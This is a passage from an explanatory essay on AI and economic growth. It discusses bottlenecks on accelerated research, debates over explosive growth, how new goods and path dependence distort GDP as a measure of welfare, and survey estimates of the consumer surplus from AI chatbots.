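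MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while people keep their usual pace. They compare this to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and his colleagues would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course. So a real accelerated decade would probably be more dangerous than the thought experiment, because leaders would have less time to think about each invention than their predecessors did.

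*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) predicts more narrowly that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. Amodei, who trained in biology and is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this a "compressed 21st century". He defines powerful AI as AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

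Amodei argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than once, which suggests that talent is scarce. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that a shortage of ideas has held biology back, but weaker evidence that hundreds of similar discoveries remain to be made, which Amodei infers partly from his own experience as a biologist.

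He is less confident about economic growth than about biology, because economies depend more on laws, habits and institutions. Growth of 20% a year in developing countries is his "dream scenario", not his forecast. A reader could accept everything he says about medicine and still expect world output to grow much more slowly than 30% a year.

### Steps that nobody can speed up

Suppose a project consists of steps that have to happen one after another. A fraction f of the total time goes on steps that nobody can shorten, and the rest becomes s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

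1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

A drug might take ten years to develop, including two years of waiting to see how patients do. If AI makes the other eight years of work ten times as fast but the wait stays the same, the project takes 2.8 years, with 0.8 years of work and two of waiting. Development as a whole is then about 3.6 times as fast.

| Share of time that is fixed | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Rest instantaneous |
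|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Even a small share of time that can't be compressed greatly limits overall acceleration. If a tenth of the time behind a century's progress is waiting that nobody can shorten or overlap, the waiting alone would take a full decade. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law. It is also the formula the previous section used for output when tasks have an elasticity of substitution of ½, with shares of time in place of the weights on tasks.

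In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) generalises the idea to whole fields of research. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The same AI can therefore have very different effects on software design and cancer drug development.

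Running projects in parallel produces more results, but it doesn't make any one project faster. A thousand laboratories could develop a thousand drugs in the same 2.8 years. But if a cure takes three rounds of drug development, each learning from the one before, it takes 8.4 years however many laboratories there are. Benjamin Jones gives a similar example about travel. Shortening a trip requires inventing a faster vehicle, because adding self-driving cars only carries more passengers, and heavy traffic may even slow them down.

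This is roughly why Amodei expects biology to speed up about tenfold but is very sceptical that it could make a hundred years of progress in one year. He accepts that experiments take a minimum amount of time and that researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times. Since that delay is roughly constant, he is more open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. But he thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on each other, and that trials can be quick when a treatment clearly works, as with the Covid vaccines that regulators approved in nine months. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish and needs only a few attempts, there is time for that within five to ten years but not within one.

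MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies to the worry about slow experiments. Overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. Abundant AI labour could also design much better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Finally, developers could train AI researchers specifically for science, whereas human brains did not evolve for it.

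The reply about averages works only if "a century of progress" means an average across fields. A decade with a hundred years of progress in mathematics and no new medicine might reach the right average, but it wouldn't contain what people expect from the next hundred years. The average also depends on how one weights the fields, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy because it has become so productive.

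The other two replies are stronger, but how strong depends on the equation used. MacAskill and Moorhouse first assume that thinking can substitute for equipment without limit, at a diminishing rate. On that assumption, a shortage of equipment and physical labour multiplies the thinking needed to reach ten times the normal pace of research by about 3.7. After rounding up generously, they require a 10,000-fold increase in research effort over the decade, which their conservative scenario easily exceeds.

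In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative equation that they credit to Trammell. If researchers start with the work that is easiest to divide up, each further increase in their number helps less, and progress rises with the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it. Leaving aside that ideas get harder to find, ten million times the effort would make progress about 178,000 times as fast under the original equation and about 13 times as fast under the alternative. That is still more than tenfold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find. They still consider a century of technology in a decade more likely than not. We can't use past data to determine which equation is right, because the two give similar results for small changes in research effort, the only kind anyone has observed.

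### Whether history offers a precedent

Benjamin Jones also reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, and he thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely. He objected, among other things, to treating the earlier tenfold rise, from 0.3% to 3%, as a precedent. If the early rate was 0.1%, growth rose thirtyfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones asks whether we should then expect growth of 300%, or infinite growth. The increase in percentage points depends much less on the starting rate. Growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, and reaching 30% would take another 27.

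Davidson agreed that the ratio is fragile and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine two economists in 1600 who believe that growth has risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. One thinks another tenfold rise is possible. The other points out that growth has never risen by more than about 0.3 points and considers 3% absurd, since the economy would double about every 25 years. The second economist would have been wrong. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would rule out arbitrarily low starting points.

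His example works partly because we know what happened after 1600. An economist in 1900 who expected another tenfold rise during the 20th century would have been wrong too. We can't tell from so few accelerations whether to count in ratios or in percentage points. They give little reason either to expect 30% growth or to rule it out, so the case for it has to rest on whether machines can replace labour.

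The same disagreement is behind Jones's most striking comparison. He notes that after 25 years of 30% growth in income per person, people would be about 1,000 times richer (more precisely, about 700 times), while the average American today is only about 100 times richer than someone at the edge of starvation. Those 25 years would therefore have to bring ten times the gains of all human history. But a 700-fold rise is 9.5 doublings and a hundredfold rise is 6.6, so measured in doublings, the 25 years would bring about 1.4 times the gains of all history, which is smaller but still astonishing.

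Davidson replied that for most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, so income understates past progress. Jones partly accepted this. He also thought a limited burst of 30% growth, lasting perhaps a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. A century of 30% growth would make people about 250 billion times richer.

They also disagreed about how much would have to be new. Davidson pointed out that some people already consume more than $1 million in goods and services a year, compared with a world average of about $10,000. If AI let everyone live like them, output would rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30% annual growth, and he thought this wouldn't require much new infrastructure. Jones answered that most countries are poor because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and that he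 saw no argument for how AI would solve them. Rich people also spend a lot on things that are hard to multiply, such as houses in the best places. But if Davidson's path were possible, growth could be explosive without anyone inventing a new consumer product.

### The same history, or a different one

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, considers the most ambitious version of the argument, in which robots that can do everything people do, but a hundred times as fast, could carry out the next thousand years of discoveries, products and social changes in ten. He finds this a powerful but not conclusive reason to expect explosive growth.

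Even if the robots did exactly this, measured growth would be a hundred times as fast only if it would otherwise have stayed at today's rate for a thousand years. The same condition applies to compressing a single century into a decade. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's central estimate is a 40% chance that growth will slow until world output doubles only about every 50 years by 2100. At that pace, output would rise fourfold in a century. Fitting that century into a decade would give growth of about 15% a year, half the rate Davidson calls explosive.

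Trammell sees two further gaps. First, some technological development may be impossible to do in parallel, and if that development is important enough, economic history has something like a speed limit. Second, although he still expects development to accelerate, robots can copy themselves faster than they can invent their successors. They might fill the world with one generation of machines and run short of natural resources before designing the next.

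The robots could change the direction of history as well as its speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development. Inventions would then arrive in a different order, some perhaps decades before others that would normally have come first. Trammell argues that if robots sped up the introduction of new consumer goods more than research as a whole, people could be better off even though measured growth was slower.

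## How new goods can hold down measured growth while technology advances

Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that measured growth could slow while people become better off faster, even if statisticians recorded every price and quantity perfectly. This could happen because measured growth weights each good by its share of spending, a rule that works perfectly only under certain conditions.

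### When real GDP tracks welfare exactly

Real GDP growth equals growth in welfare if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. Preferences are homothetic if multiplying all quantities by the same number never changes which of two bundles a person prefers. For example, someone who prefers two loaves and one hour of computing to one loaf and three hours must also prefer 200 loaves and 100 hours to 100 loaves and 300 hours. With such preferences, a rich person buys the same mix of goods as a poor person, only more.

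Economists can represent such preferences by a utility function U for which U(kx) = kU(x), so doubling every quantity doubles U. This doesn't mean that people become twice as happy, since U only ranks bundles. Trammell uses it to show why spending shares are the right weights. Shoppers who can't influence prices buy each good until its price is proportional to Uᵢ, the extra utility from one more unit. Good i's share of spending is therefore Uᵢxᵢ / Σ Uⱼxⱼ, where xᵢ is its quantity. Because doubling everything doubles U, a theorem of Euler's makes the denominator equal to U itself, so

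g = Σ sᵢ gᵢ = Σ (Uᵢxᵢ / U) gᵢ = (dU/dt) / U

The weighted average is exactly the growth rate of U. This result is about consumption, but Trammell extends it to GDP by defining real GDP as what people could consume if they saved nothing.

U depends only on what people consume now, so the order in which goods became abundant doesn't matter. If one good adds 1% to real GDP this year and another adds 2% next year, the total would be about 3% in either order. Without common, homothetic preferences, the order can matter, which economists call path dependence, because growth in one good changes the weight on the other.

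The theorem can apply even to the bread and computing economy of the first section, where measured growth fell from 9.4% to 2.4% as spending moved towards bread. Those prices and quantities fit homothetic preferences with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.56, so measured growth could track welfare exactly, including the slowdown. Once people have plenty of computing, more of it adds little to their welfare unless they also get more bread. The Baumol effect alone therefore doesn't make GDP a bad measure of welfare.

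Real preferences aren't homothetic. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. If technology can develop in any direction, path dependence is ruled out only if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. Economists have known this since the 1970s, but *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) argues that they commonly ignore it. The paper proposes a different welfare measure, based on what people pay to reduce their risk of death. The UCLA economists Baqaee and Burstein use the Covid-19 crisis to show that real GDP is unreliable as a measure of either welfare or production.

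### Food and string quartets

Trammell's simplest example is an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once there are enough performances to matter, their number grows 1% a year. People can get only a limited amount of satisfaction from either good in a day. As food becomes plentiful, an extra meal loses value faster than an extra performance does, so spending shifts to quartets.

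For example, suppose each good gives utility c / (1 + c), where c is its quantity, so the utility from one good can approach 1 but never exceed it. This is a simple case of the function Trammell uses. Suppose also that people have one unit of each good in year 0.

| Year | Food | Quartets | Quartets' share of spending | Real GDP growth | Utility | Utility if quartets didn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
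| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 11 | 1.6 | 76% | 2.0% | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 131 | 2.7 | 96% | 1.1% | 1.72 | 0.99 |

Without quartets, growth would have stayed at 5% forever. People who have them eat just as well and enjoy music too, so they are better off in every year. Yet over the century their real GDP grows only about sevenfold, while a food-only economy's grows 131-fold. If statisticians also counted the full benefit of the quartets' arrival, real GDP would be multiplied by another 3.5, for total growth of still only about 25-fold.

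These preferences aren't homothetic because people get tired of each good and can do without either. One unit of food gives more utility than a tenth of a unit of each good (0.50 against 0.18). If both bundles are 100 times larger, the preference reverses, because ten units of each good give 1.82 and a hundred units of food give only 0.99.

The example also shows path dependence. If the quartets vanish after year 100, people have 131 units of food and nothing else, as if nobody had ever invented quartets. But quartets made up 96% of spending when they vanished, so their loss reduces real GDP far more than their arrival raised it. Real GDP ends up at about 8% of its level before their invention, even though people have 131 times as much food. If quartets had never existed, real GDP would have risen 131-fold, so two economies with identical production would have real GDPs that differ by a factor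 of about 1,700.

A measure of production should have the same value for the same output, so it doesn't help to say that GDP measures production rather than welfare. Trammell and Jones make a similar point about the version that still includes quartets, where the economy with arbitrarily more GDP is worse to live in.

Other utility functions of this type would give different numbers, but growth would still fall towards 1%. The example shows that measured growth and welfare can move in opposite directions. Whether real economies behave like this depends on how quickly new goods grow and how soon people get tired of old ones.

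Path dependence can also inflate GDP. Homothetic preferences prevent path dependence only if they stay the same over time, and fashions change. Suppose the quantity of a fashionable good doubles while it makes up 10% of spending, then halves after people have lost interest and it makes up 1%. The boom adds about 7% to real GDP and the bust subtracts less than 1%, so measured output ends up 6% higher even though people consume the same amount as at the start.

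### Goods that become free one after another

In the quartet example, measured growth slows because production of the new good grows slowly. But Trammell's second model shows that measured growth may never speed up even if every good eventually becomes unlimited and free.

The model has infinitely many goods, numbered continuously from zero. Good n becomes free at time n. Before then, its price per unit equals the time left, so it costs 0.5 with half a period to go. Everyone has a fixed budget of ¼, and the utility from a quantity x of any good is 1 − e⁻ˣ, which again can't exceed 1.

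Let i be the time until a good becomes free. With this budget, people buy only goods that are less than one period from becoming free, and they buy −ln i units of each. The good's weight in GDP is its spending divided by the total budget:

weight = 4 × i × (−ln i)

Its quantity grows as i shrinks, at a proportional rate of

growth = 1 / (i × (−ln i))

When these are multiplied, everything except the 4 cancels.

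| Time until free (i) | Quantity bought | Weight in spending | Growth rate per period | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 10.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.39 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.92 | 4.3 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.18 | 21.7 | 4 |

Some weights are above one because the goods form a continuum and the weights are densities, which average to one across all goods people pay for. A good that has just appeared or is about to become free grows extremely fast, but people spend almost nothing on it. In between, people spend more on it, but it grows more slowly. Real GDP growth is therefore always 400% per period. The length of a period is arbitrary, so if a period is a century, growth is 4% a year.

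Trammell uses books as an example. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so production of that book has in a sense already exploded. But readers now spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Measured growth could stay constant even if the old goods never became free and were still counted. If productivity grew extremely fast but remained finite, the old goods' falling share of spending could still offset their rising growth rate.

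He tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been nearly constant since families became smaller and new kinds of goods replaced population as the main source of growth. He cites work by the economist James Bessen, who found that several important types of goods took up a rising share of GDP and then a falling one. This supports the model's assumption about spending, but it doesn't show that the two effects cancel as neatly in a real economy.

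*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2024) uses similar reasoning to explain steady growth with a constant number of new goods per year. In the model, real GDP can keep growing even though the quantity, quality and variety of goods don't grow exponentially. For example, one new product might appear each decade, take up 10% of spending and grow by 50% a year, while production of everything else stays constant. Measured growth would then be 5% a year, and real GDP would rise more than a hundredfold in a century with only ten new products. A steady growth rate is consistent with progress that is much slower, or much faster, than most people would assume.

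### Why comparisons between countries are a poor guide to the future

Despite these problems, GDP works well in practice. People in countries with higher GDP per person nearly always live better. Within a country, booms are better than recessions, and recent decades are better than earlier centuries. Trammell accepts these facts but argues that they don't show whether higher growth is better when we compare different ways technology could develop from here. He thinks that, of two random futures, we should often hope for the one in which GDP has grown more slowly by 2046.

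He illustrates this with a world in which people invent goods in a fixed order. The quantity of the first grows by 5% a year, that of the second by 2.5%, and that of the nth by 5/n%. In the long run, total growth falls to the rate of the slowest good. A world that stops at one good grows by 5% a year forever, while one that invents five eventually grows by only 1%. More goods always make people better off, so across these possible futures, growth and prosperity are perfectly negatively correlated.

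Yet anyone living in one of these worlds would see all the usual positive correlations. At any given time, richer countries could afford more of every good that existed. A bad harvest would make people worse off and reduce GDP in the same year. Over centuries, both technology and GDP would rise. We have seen only one history, so we can't use past data to measure the correlation across alternative ones.

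The example depends on later goods growing more slowly than earlier ones, which isn't generally true. Semiconductor production, for instance, has grown much faster than live music. Trammell gives two reasons why inventing more goods could still slow growth. First, a fixed number of researchers working on n goods have to divide their efforts, so each good may improve only 1/n times as fast. In some growth models, this explains why a large increase in the number of researchers hasn't made growth accelerate. Second, where producers learn by doing, output of a new and expensive good may rise slowly because they make so little of it at first.

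Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither determines how strong the overall effect is. The fixed-order example proves that the correlation across possible futures can be negative. Trammell believes that in reality it is weak over 20 years or more, but this is a judgement. He acknowledges that a precise claim would require agreed probabilities for different technology paths, which he doesn't try to provide.

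### Old prices or new ones

A different criticism of GDP concerns its weights. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, points out that US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. He lists the things on his desk, including a laptop, a smartphone and an internet connection, and guesses that the equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times an average income in 1960, if anyone could have made it at all. At those 1960 prices, output should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

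Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explains the gap with a hypothetical economy that makes only apples and brass. At first, both cost $1 a unit, and people buy three units of each. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it and still three of apples. Output triples from $6 to $18 when measured at the old prices, but rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones. When a good becomes very cheap, both its past and present quantities add little to output measured at recent prices. He concludes that real GDP growth mostly tracks growth in the goods that technology has changed least.

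Wentworth therefore thinks that smooth GDP growth through every past technological revolution is almost no evidence that AI progress will be smooth, though forecasters sometimes cite it as such. He expects real GDP to look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because some goods, such as paintings by the old masters, would be no easier to produce and would dominate the figures.

Wentworth's calculation uses the prices of one recent year, although he notes that US statisticians chain their figures. One reader says nearly all OECD countries do the same. For apples and brass, the Fisher index is √(3 × 1.36) ≈ 2.02, so measured output would about double instead of rising by 36%. Chain-weighting gives a technological revolution a large weight while people still spend a lot on its products, and reduces that weight only as their share of spending falls. Wentworth accepts that rapid growth in one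 sector raises chained GDP for a few years, but he thinks the overall lesson is similar over long periods.

Whether a good's share of GDP shrinks as its price falls depends on how much more of it people buy. In the brass example, the price falls to a tenth but people buy only five times as much, so spending on brass halves. If they bought ten times as much, its share would stay at 50%, and further improvements would count as heavily as before. If they bought twenty times as much, its share would rise. Wentworth's conclusion therefore describes a common case but isn't a general property of GDP.

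One alternative is to go back to fixed base-year prices. Wentworth thinks output at 1960 prices is about the right measure of how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, so output at today's prices is a good guide to how strange the future would look to us. He doesn't recommend fixed-price output as a measure of welfare, and he notes the practical problem that nobody knows what a smartphone would have cost in 1960.

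Fixed prices solve the problem of path dependence. At year 0 prices, the economy with string quartets has an output of 134 after a century and the economy without them has 131, whatever happened in between. This ranks the two correctly, although it makes the quartets seem almost worthless.

Trammell rejects fixed prices because they would greatly overstate growth when a good suddenly becomes free. He imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. The oceans hold about 1.3 × 10²¹ litres, so at a fixed price of $2 a litre the juice would be worth more than twenty million times current world output. People on the beach would have free orange juice, but the economy wouldn't have exploded in any meaningful sense. Chain-weighting handles this case sensibly, because juice would lose its weight in the index as it became worthless.

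The orange juice example also counts against Wentworth's narrower claim about strangeness. An ocean of juice would be strange, but not twenty million times as strange as everything people now produce in a year. Trammell tentatively suggests that ordinary real GDP growth may be a better guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if the attention people give each good is roughly proportional to what they spend on it. Even then, the same overall change could feel more or less wild depending on what happened along the way.

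### Whether AI would differ from past automation

None of these examples requires AI, but Trammell has also constructed one in which machines take over all production and make a new good possible at the same time. People gradually tire of the first good, and x₁ units of it give them utility ln x₁. Each unit of the new good adds the same amount of utility. Productivity in both grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year for 14 years, until people can make about 67 times as much as before. They then choose one unit of the first good and 66 of the second.

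After that, production of the first good doubles every year while production of the second stops growing. The first good gets cheaper as fast as it becomes more plentiful, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. Measured growth is 100% / 67, or about 1.5% a year, down from 2% before automation. If nobody had invented the second good, measured growth would now be 100% a year, but everyone would be much worse off.

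Readers objected that this is still the Baumol effect, and that it comes from the utility function and has little to do with automation. Past automation also brought new goods, and they saw no special reason for AI to affect spending differently, so history should be a reasonable guide. Trammell agrees that the mechanism is Baumol's, but says it doesn't require any task that only people can do, so showing that machines can do everything wouldn't answer this version of the argument. Most economists who expect bottlenecks do have such tasks in mind.

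He also agrees that growth would rise a lot if AI only sped the economy along its existing path, but he thinks AI could change the path too. History doesn't settle this disagreement. New goods have appeared throughout the past century without stopping growth, which is some reassurance. But if Trammell is right about why growth has been so steady, new goods have been holding it down all along, and a faster supply of them might do so again.

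Another objection was that automation normally means making something more cheaply rather than making something previously impossible. It is hard to think of a product that people couldn't make without full automation, even at great expense. Trammell accepted the point about wording and now describes his example as full automation plus new goods. The distinction matters less than it seems to, because a good too expensive for anyone to buy has the same effect on GDP as one that doesn't exist.

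The most substantial objection is that the slowdown requires people to get tired of the goods that machines can multiply fastest. If even some people have unlimited ambitions, such as building planet-sized computers or exploring other galaxies, they will keep spending on whatever grows quickly, and measured growth will be fast. As one critic put it, slow growth after full automation would imply something rather odd about human desires. Nobody knows what people a thousand times richer than us would buy, so we can't rule out the slowdown or rely on it.

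Erdil and Besiroglu show how much depends on such assumptions. They consider people who prefer to get some goods and services from other people, and they choose a utility function that excludes path dependence and makes GDP track utility perfectly. They expect AI to raise GDP by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even with some tasks left to humans. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 26 to 35 years, so growth could be explosive for decades before these preferences limited it.

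### A forecast from octopuses

Trammell doesn't conclude that growth will be slow. He would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct effect of automation.

For a central estimate, he assumes homothetic preferences and machines that can do everything. Output in the robot economy then grows at the saving rate times the number of robots each robot can build in a year. He uses animals to estimate how high that number could be. Some octopuses, which are intelligent, can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, so machines as capable as an octopus can in principle copy themselves at least that fast. He regards this as a low estimate because evolution didn't optimise octopuses for rapid copying, and each egg has to build a whole animal by itself, whereas robots could use a long supply chain of specialised factories.

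If people saved 20% of output and there were enough raw materials, output would grow 50,000-fold a year, over a million times today's rate. Trammell cites work by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who argue that robots directed to multiply as fast as possible would probably approach such speeds before raw materials ran short. The argument establishes that very fast copying is physically possible, but factories are very different from octopus eggs, and the argument gives little indication of what people would want the robots to make.

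His August 2026 forecast is correspondingly wide. It concerns peak growth, which he defines as a rate that lasts long enough for output to rise about tenfold. If everything is automated, his central case is that peak growth will be six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate, and he gives a 50% chance that it will be between one and twelve orders of magnitude above. He also thinks growth could be slower than it is today. Slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could hold it back for two or three decades.

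He puts the chance of a lasting bottleneck at about one in three. In that case, some good in fixed supply would limit GDP before growth had risen more than tenfold. It could be a raw material, but also natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, good government or the human touch. Several of these would limit GDP only because people value them. If a government banned people from renting out beaches, they would be worse off, just as they would be if it banned string quartets, but spending would move to goods that machines can multiply, and measured growth would take off again.

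To combine these, he adds the one-in-three chance of a bottleneck to the chance that growth stays below ten times today's rate even without one, which is a quarter of the remaining two thirds:

⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½

His median forecast is therefore that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate, or roughly 30% a year, which is near the threshold for explosive growth. This median lies between a group of scenarios in which growth stays fairly low and another in which it becomes extremely high, and it isn't the outcome he considers most likely.

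The median is also very sensitive to the inputs. If the chance of a bottleneck were one in five instead of one in three, the probability of staying below a tenfold rise would fall from 50% to 40%, and the median would lie between a tenfold and a millionfold rise, probably in the thousands. Trammell presents the numbers as an attempt to quantify very imprecise uncertainty, and writes that he is better at generating insights than at weighing them.

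## What GDP misses when AI becomes cheaper, better or free

Trammell's argument about new goods assumes perfect statistics. In practice, statisticians are slow to include new products, miss many improvements to old ones, and record no household spending on free products. Better data could in principle fix these faults, but even perfect data would not remove path dependence. The faults matter for AI because it improves unusually fast and most of its users pay nothing.

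### The price of light

People buy lamps to light a room, so a good price index would track the cost of light rather than lamps. The economist William Nordhaus chose light to test how far ordinary price indexes fall short, because a unit of illumination is the same whether it comes from a fire or a bulb. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 9 kg of wood, then sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each with a light meter. He used such measurements to work out how much light people's work could buy in different periods.

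| Source of light | How long 60 hours of work could keep a modern bulb's worth of light burning |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Carbon filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten filament bulb, 1920 | more than 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

The cost fell by a factor of about 500,000 from the first row to the last. Nordhaus (1994) estimates in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that traditional indexes have overstated growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800, and so understated growth in output by the same factor. Spread over about 190 years, that is an error of just under 4% a year, which would be hard to notice in any one year's figures.

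The effect on GDP was much smaller, because people spent only part of their income on light. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, the average person used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, and each unit of light cost less than a three-thousandth as much. GDP per person rose 15-fold over the same period. These figures imply that real spending on light little more than doubled, so its share of income fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. A correct price index would therefore have raised measured growth most in the early decades, when light was a larger share of spending.

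The ideal index would compare the minimum people must spend to be equally well off in two periods. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, illustrate this by asking whether a reader with $1,000 would rather order from the Sears catalogue of 1893 or the one of 1993. Official indexes imply that living equally well took more than ten times as much money in 1993 as in 1893. Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would say three, five or seven times. If the right number is five instead of ten, real consumption grew twice as much over the century as the statistics show, or about 0.7 percentage points more each year. But five is a guess about preferences. They add that most people would want to use both catalogues, buying work trousers at 1893 prices and a video recorder from 1993.

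Statisticians correct for quality in some products. A hedonic adjustment treats a computer as a set of characteristics, such as speed and memory, and estimates what the same set would cost each year. Conversable Economist notes that the US consumer price index for computers, adjusted this way, fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although buyers didn't pay three quarters less, because they bought better machines. Other improvements go unrecorded. Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, complains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics added Windows 95 to the US index without adjusting for quality. Most buyers could have kept the previous version, often for less money, so they evidently thought the new one was better.

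### Products that enter the index late

Light existed before the light bulb, but an entirely new product has no earlier price for a price index to compare with its current one. The standard solution is to use a "virtual price", the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product, and treat its arrival as a fall from that price to the actual one. Buyers gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

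To estimate it, Hausman draws a straight line through the current price and quantity with the slope of the demand curve at that point. The area between this line and the current price is a triangle:

consumer surplus ≈ 0.5 × p × q / α

Here p is the price, q is the quantity, and α is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If the demand curve is a straight line, sales reach zero when the price has risen by p/α, which is the height of the triangle. Real demand curves usually bend upwards, because a few people would pay far more than everyone else, so the triangle is normally an underestimate.

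Hausman applied the method to mobile phones. *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* (NBER, 1997) reports that about 40 million Americans spent roughly $600 each on mobile service in 1996, or $24 billion in total. His conservative estimate of their surplus was also about $24 billion, which the formula gives if α is 0.5. Elsewhere he puts the gain at over $50 billion for 1994 and $111 billion for 1999. Such estimates vary a lot because they depend on what the keenest customers would have paid, which nobody observed.

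The Bureau of Labor Statistics left mobile phones out of its price index until about 15 years after they went on sale. Its figures showed telecommunications prices rising by 1.02% a year from 1988, while Hausman's corrected index showed them falling by 1.28%, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. If households spent 2% of their budgets on telecommunications, this would have lowered measured growth in real consumption by only about 0.05 percentage points a year. An error like this has to affect many products before it changes measured growth of the whole economy much.

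Even after adding mobile phones, the bureau counted only later changes in their price and left out the gain from their arrival. Counting such gains would make GDP a better measure of welfare, but GDP would still be path-dependent, as Trammell's quartet economy shows.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Free products create a larger gap because using them adds nothing to household consumption in the national accounts. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users. About 96% of users were therefore not on that plan.

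GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is an attempt to include what such users gain. Brynjolfsson (2025), one of its developers, defines the benefit of a free product as the extra money a person would need to be equally well off without it. He and his colleagues estimate this by asking people how much money they would accept to give the product up. The median answer for Wikipedia was $150 a year.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, used this method to value AI chatbots. They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026, and asked each whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in return for a certain sum. Each person received a single offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. People find it easier to accept or refuse an offer than to name a price, and the random amounts show how many would accept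 at each level. To fill in the gaps between the offers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers:

share who accept an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b ln p)))

The median valuation is the offer that half of people would accept, e^(−a/b). The mean is the area under the curve that plots the share of people who refuse each offer, from $0 to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
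|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The totals are the mean valuation times the number of users times twelve. By comparison, consumer revenue from these tools was about $14 billion worldwide in 2025. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the paper's estimates, puts the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. All the growth since March came from new users, and the average valuation fell slightly.

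The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. About 12% refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for roughly $60 of the $124.50 mean. The true mean could be much higher, since some of them might have wanted $5,000. It could also be lower, because nobody had to go without AI or was paid to do so, and people's answers to hypothetical questions can differ from what they would do.

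Earlier estimates also varied. In March 2025 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) put the benefit to consumers in 2024 at around $50 billion. Collis later estimated $97 billion for the same year, based on 82.3 million users and an average benefit of $98 a month each. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias is probably similar in each survey, so changes over time are more reliable than levels.

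The consumer surplus from AI rose by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026, about 0.2% of US GDP. Adding this increase to GDP would raise measured growth noticeably, but growth would still look ordinary. It might also count some benefits twice, since nearly half of the users surveyed use AI for work, where it can already increase what their employers sell. Conventional GDP also omits the surplus from bread, water and coffee, so economists who add it only for AI can't compare the result with the rest of GDP.

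### Output that grows 39-fold a year

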